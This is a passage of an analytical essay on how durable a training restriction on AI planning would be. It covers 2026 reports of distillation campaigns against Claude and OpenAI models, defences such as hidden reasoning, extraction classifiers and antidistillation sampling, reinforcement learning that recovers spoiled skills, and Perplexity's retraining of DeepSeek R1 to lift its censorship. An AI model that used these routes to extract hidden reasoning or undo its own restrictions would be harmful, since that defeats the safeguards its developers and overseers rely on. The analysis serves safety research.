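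Experiments with refusals and password locks overstate how easily fine-tuning could produce planning in a model that never developed it. One demonstration can restore a locked skill because the whole skill is still in the weights. These results are a better guide to a model that learned to plan and later had the ability suppressed.

Experiments that filter out facts probably overstate how durable a restriction on planning would be. A model that has lost a thousand unrelated facts has to see nearly all of them again to relearn them. But planning is at least partly a method, and a method learned from some problems can work on others. Xu and colleagues' models learned to backtrack in writing after very little training. A restricted model might need much more training, but there is no reason to expect the amount to grow with the number of problems it should be able to solve.

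Practice can also replace missing examples of a skill. A model can discover a better way to solve puzzles if a checker rewards its successes. It has to succeed occasionally for this to work, as the locked math models showed, but a few demonstrations could get it to that point. Practice is less useful for learning facts. A model that repeatedly guesses when a treaty took effect can learn the date only if someone tells it which guess is right, and even then it learns only that one date.

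Filtering out planning would also be less complete. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* worked because hazardous biology has a distinctive vocabulary, which planning lacks. Concordia AI and Z.AI also point out that researchers have not established which training text produces which abilities. The examples a filter missed could then be enough for reinforcement learning to build on, as in Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiments.

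There is also reason to think planning would be harder to restore than facts. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that planning consists of more than one ability, and that models may largely lack one of them. If that ability takes a long time to develop, fine-tuning on a small set of traces might restore only a narrow version of planning.

For written planning on a well-defined kind of problem, the reasons to expect recovery with little training seem stronger than the reasons to doubt it. If so, the *Deep Ignorance* figures are better read as an optimistic estimate of how long a restriction would last. For general planning, it is unclear which reasons are stronger, because no experiment has separated the training needed to learn a search method from the training needed to learn everything else that planning requires.

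Lee and colleagues' design could help separate them. Researchers could train one small model on several kinds of puzzle with written searches, and a control on the same puzzles without any searches. They would then suppress search in the first model, distill the suppressed model into a fresh network, and count how many search traces each of the three models needs before it can search. Testing the models on a kind of puzzle left out of the retraining would show whether the traces had restored a general method or only the ability to solve familiar puzzles.

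## Reports of copying from deployed systems and the defences tried

Companies that sell access to their models usually forbid customers to train competing models on the output. Since early 2026, several of these companies have reported that rivals are doing so on a large scale. Their reports indicate how much output a determined copier can collect. The companies have also tested ways of making their output less useful for training, and these tests are more relevant to whether a limit on planning could last.

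### The reported campaigns

Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported copying by Chinese AI companies, and called Anthropic's report the most detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

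| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

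Most of these requests involved the kind of long, tool-using task that small students have learned from a teacher's trajectories. But some provided a reward signal for reinforcement learning, as when DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A student trained that way makes its own attempts instead of imitating the stronger model's plans, so a company that watched only for copied plans would miss these grading requests.

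OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes a smaller campaign that targeted only the model reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had found 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it shut the operation down.

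The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation that same month, in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework on open-weight risks with Concordia AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They cited the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation was the core of the companies' development work and "not a supplement" to it.

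Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't come out until September 2025, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems don't show that the campaigns didn't happen, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were distilled from which.

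### Denials, criticism and interests

DeepSeek's researchers had denied an earlier version of the accusation in 2025. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that they had not deliberately included OpenAI models' output in the late stage of pretraining, and that any such text came from ordinary web pages. They also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Both statements concern OpenAI and predate Anthropic's report, so they don't address its claims.

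OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the July activity on people working for Moonshot AI. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, citing security. He asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply.

Other critics accept that the copying happened but object to how US officials describe it. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen (2026) compares two government documents from September 2026. On September 1, the Justice Department argued in a copyright case that OpenAI may train on newspaper articles without a license because training is fair use. Eight days later, the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on the outputs of US models. Klaassen thinks these positions are inconsistent. The two cases differ in one respect, since customers of OpenAI and Anthropic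 agree to terms that forbid this use. Toner describes the breach as a contractual violation. That is much less serious than the "malicious" extraction described in the advisory.

Distillation is also common among US developers. *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2's Olmo models as distilled from both open and closed models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had ever distilled technology from OpenAI, Musk began his answer by saying that AI companies generally do.

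The accusers have a commercial interest in being believed. The companies they name sell competing models, often for much less, and give away the weights. Anthropic uses its report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, saying that people unaware of the copying would take Chinese progress as evidence that the controls don't work. OpenAI has also asked for tighter chip controls, and for a law that would let the government sanction foreign companies that extract capabilities. But only the accusers have the server logs, and they lose paying customers when they block the copiers. I expect their counts of suspicious requests to be roughly right, but I put less weight on what the accusers infer from them.

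### Why the reports don't measure what copying contributed

In its February report, Anthropic claimed that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic didn't measure this dependence, and nobody outside the accused companies could.

A log of requests shows what a copier asked for, but not which answers went into training or how much they improved the model. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of that improvement. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, but its 150,000 exchanges were still 150 times the number of examples Muennighoff and colleagues used to train s1. They could have made a large difference if they were well chosen, but might have made very little if DeepSeek mostly used them to grade answers or to compare Claude with its own models.

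To isolate the effect of copying, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without it. An accused company could do this but has no reason to publish the result. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the ability came from copying or from another source, such as the company's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no worked examples. Interconnects said the core question about Anthropic's accusations is how much the copying helped.

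Even a precise answer would be only partly relevant to a restriction on planning, because all the accused companies started from capable models with ordinary pretraining, which could already reason in steps. The reports therefore concern models that could already plan and got better by copying others. They do show that someone who wanted many agent trajectories from closed models could get them in 2025 and early 2026, despite the terms of service.

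### Hiding the reasoning

The main defense is to hide the reasoning trace from customers and show them a summary instead. This protects the company only if student models learn much less from summaries than from the traces.

OpenAI tested this on its own models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, includes an experiment whose details appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site. The teacher was a model of the Astra class, working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on the summaries that customers see and the other on the exact traces. Both then went through a short period of reinforcement learning. The tests measured skill in computer security, and these are the scores when the students could use about 520,000 tokens, the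 largest amount allowed:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Students trained on exact traces did better in every row, but the order could reverse when they had less room to reason. When OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the one trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. The article doesn't give a reason, but a student that has learned to write very long traces may run out of space.

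OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much ability a copier gets. That seems right for long problems in this field. But the published comparison doesn't include a student trained without both summaries and traces, so there is no way to tell how much of the total gain the summaries alone provided. The comparison also used only one student model and one training recipe, though OpenAI plans to try others.

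Anthropic has reported a similar comparison for software engineering. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and students trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. A student that never sees the full reasoning can therefore resolve most of these software issues, although the students' scores before training are again missing. The result is consistent with what Griot and colleagues found for shortened traces on ordinary question sets, and with the work of Kopiczko and colleagues, whose students improved after training on a teacher's actions alone, which a service can't hide.

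Hiding a model's reasoning traces protects against copying only if users can't extract them. By November 2026 OpenAI had trained its models to recognize and refuse requests for their reasoning, and had added classifiers that screen both requests and responses. It tested these measures with six attacking models that adapted their approach as they tried to extract reasoning and had no more information than an outside customer would.

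| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, defenses at release | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The two columns differ in both the model and the defenses, so the improvement isn't due to the new defenses alone. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports a comparable change in actual use, with "early evidence" that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by around 90% to 99%.

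How much a reduction like this helps depends on how many traces a copier needs. OpenAI's July figure of 16,000 prompts counts attempts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many worked. At the success rate in the first column, they would have produced about 8,600 traces, many more than the thousand that s1 needed. At 0.2%, they would produce about 32. A copier would then need around 500,000 attempts to get a thousand traces. That is fewer than the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot or MiniMax, but each attempt now also risks getting the account closed, and OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These defenses have probably made collecting traces much harder, but not impossible.

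A copier may also not need the original traces, because researchers have recovered usable reasoning from what services display.

The defenses can disrupt legitimate use and reduce revenue. Some developers have to change how their software handles conversations, or the model loses its earlier reasoning and has to start again. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests, and it charges for blocked requests. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's report gives no figure for mistaken blocks. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. A company with less money or more competition might keep those customers.

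Hiding a model's reasoning also works against some proposals to cap model depth, which are meant to force long plans into text that people can read. If the company hides that text, only the company can read it, and customers who run agents lose the chance to notice that a plan is going wrong. Letting outside auditors see the traces would keep some of the benefit.

These defences protect only models that stay on a company's servers, because anyone who downloads a reasoning model can record its full traces.

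### Altering the outputs

A company can also leave the reasoning visible but alter it to make it poor training data for another model. Similarly, the US agencies advise companies to subtly change their responses to suspected distillers so that the copying is less useful.

Random damage probably wouldn't be enough. Stechly and colleagues' students learned from search traces that belonged to other problems, and nearly half of the traces that trained s1 led to a wrong answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) instead chooses each word for the harm it would do to a student. Normally a model picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. The method changes those probabilities:

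$$P(v) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here v is a candidate for the next token, p_T(v) is the probability the teacher gives it, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random ordinary sampling is. Δ(v) estimates how much training on v would worsen a student's performance on a chosen test, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. When λ is zero, the teacher samples as usual.

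The company doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it calculates Δ with a stand-in, a small model of its own. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the test. Then it compares the two:

$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \log p_{\text{original}}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

where ε is the size of the move. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original does, then training on that token would pull a student towards the worsened copy, so the method favors it.

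Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens. It gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 40%, and both would lead to a correct answer. If Δ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, then with λ and τ both at 1 the weights become 0.6 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.36, and 0.4 × e^(0.5), or about 0.66. The teacher now picks the second token 64% of the time. No single choice like this need be wrong, but over thousands of tokens they add up. (These numbers are an illustration.)

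The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH. At the same level of teacher accuracy, students trained on the altered traces did considerably worse than those trained on normally sampled traces. According to a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% when the teacher's accuracy was 80%.

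That is a significant loss, but a student that scores 45% has still learned something. Most of the text in the altered traces was reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in problems about schoolchildren's money. DeepSeek's filter for R1's traces mainly checked whether the answer was right, so it would let many of these traces through. A filter that checked for out-of-place text might catch them, and the speaker conceded that people could find ways around the method.

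The company also has to decide who gets the altered text. If everyone does, paying customers get a less accurate model. If only suspected distillers do, the defense is no better than the company's ability to spot them, and a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

Using the method to protect planning is also difficult because the company has to choose a test for the student to fail, and the published results are for math. A student made worse at math might still learn planning skills from the same traces, such as listing options and going back from a dead end.

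### Reinforcement learning after distillation

All these defenses are meant to spoil the material a student model imitates, but a copier can follow imitation with reinforcement learning. If the student can already solve a problem occasionally, this further training can make it succeed more often.

Javaheri and colleagues reported in September 2026 that a student trained on mildly altered traces caught up after reinforcement learning. Stronger alterations might damage a student too much for it to recover, but they would make the teacher's answers less useful to paying users.

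OpenAI's own experiment supports the same conclusion. On SEC-bench Pro, a short period of reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%. The first score alone would have suggested that the defense worked, but the second was more than twice what the student trained on exact traces had scored before its own reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, the student trained on summaries scored 26.2% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20.3% for the other student before it. In this experiment, reinforcement learning improved scores more than access to the hidden reasoning did.

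It didn't erase the advantage of exact traces, however. The gap between the two students shrank from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but grew from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. The student with the better start may have had more kinds of success to build on, and further training might have widened or narrowed the gap. I don't think two tests and one student are enough to say when the gap should close.

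In theory, a defense's effect depends on whether the student can still succeed at all after training on the spoiled material. The parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that making a student ten times less likely to search properly may only delay it. Reducing that likelihood to practically zero could stop the student, as happened with Greenblatt and colleagues' model that wrote random tokens, but no test of hidden or altered traces has shown this.

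A company will therefore overestimate its defenses if it tests student models only right after imitation. It would do better to train the students further with reinforcement learning and report how much they needed. This applies mainly where a program can check success, as in math, code and these security tests. In other areas, spoiled traces might hinder a copier much more.

### A restriction removed from released weights

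When a developer releases a model's weights, it can't protect the model by guarding its outputs, because people can retrain the model itself. They commonly do this to remove refusals. In one well-documented and harmless case, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, which DeepSeek had trained to avoid questions that the Chinese government censors or to answer them with official positions. Perplexity released its version, R1 1776, in February 2025, after retraining it to answer those questions factually.

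Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It then fine-tuned R1 and DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model on factual answers that included reasoning. On Perplexity's own test, the share of censored responses from the distilled model fell from about 80% to 0.2%. The model's reasoning scores did not drop, staying at 70% on the 2024 AIME and going from 94.5% to 94.8% on MATH-500.

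The removal may not have been complete. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision. But when its weights were stored with fewer bits, as people often do to run a large model on cheaper hardware, it again refused some questions in line with official positions. The retraining seems to have suppressed the old behavior without erasing it. Unlearning has the same weakness, although in this case the shallow change lifted a restriction.

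Perplexity used forty thousand prompts, far more than the one or two demonstrations that unlocked some of Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Its figure is a poor estimate of how many prompts recovery requires, because the company wanted a product that worked across hundreds of topics and several languages and wasn't trying to minimise the number. The case is a fair example of what an ordinary company will do to a released model within weeks if it dislikes a restriction.

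R1 1776 is comparable only to the shallowest limit on planning, where a model has the ability but doesn't use it. R1 already had the information and reasoning it needed, and Perplexity trained it to stop withholding answers. A model that had never learned to search through possible plans would have no such ability to recover.

### How far open-weight models are behind

If closed models plan better than open ones, the best public teacher for a restricted model is the open-weight model that comes closest to them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch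 AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Some of the evidence is consistent with reading the short lag as a measure of copying. The US agencies claim that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax changed its target within a day, which suggests that a copier can start collecting data almost as soon as a new model is out. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in their gains with each generation of US models they distill.

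But a three-month lag would look the same if Moonshot had done the work itself and was slightly slower. Published research spreads methods to everyone, and companies can distill legally from open models. Access to chips and the timing of releases also affect the gap. The measured gap is uncertain too, because developers can train towards the benchmarks used to calculate it. The longer lag in cybersecurity might mean that those capabilities are harder to copy, or that open-weight developers put less effort into them.

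The difference between Kimi and Ergo is also inconclusive. If Moonshot copied and Amazon didn't, copying could have gained Moonshot about three months. But the companies also differ in their aims, staff and data, and Amazon may keep its strongest work for products it sells.

The autumn defenses could provide a better test of whether hidden reasoning had been driving open-weight progress. If it had, the gap should widen for models whose training began after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off most access to it. It was too soon to see this by early December 2026, and later comparisons will have to account for changes in chip supply over the same months.

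The cause matters for predicting whether better defenses would lengthen the lag. It matters much less to someone who wants to retrain a restricted model now, because they can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, run it, and keep every token it generates.
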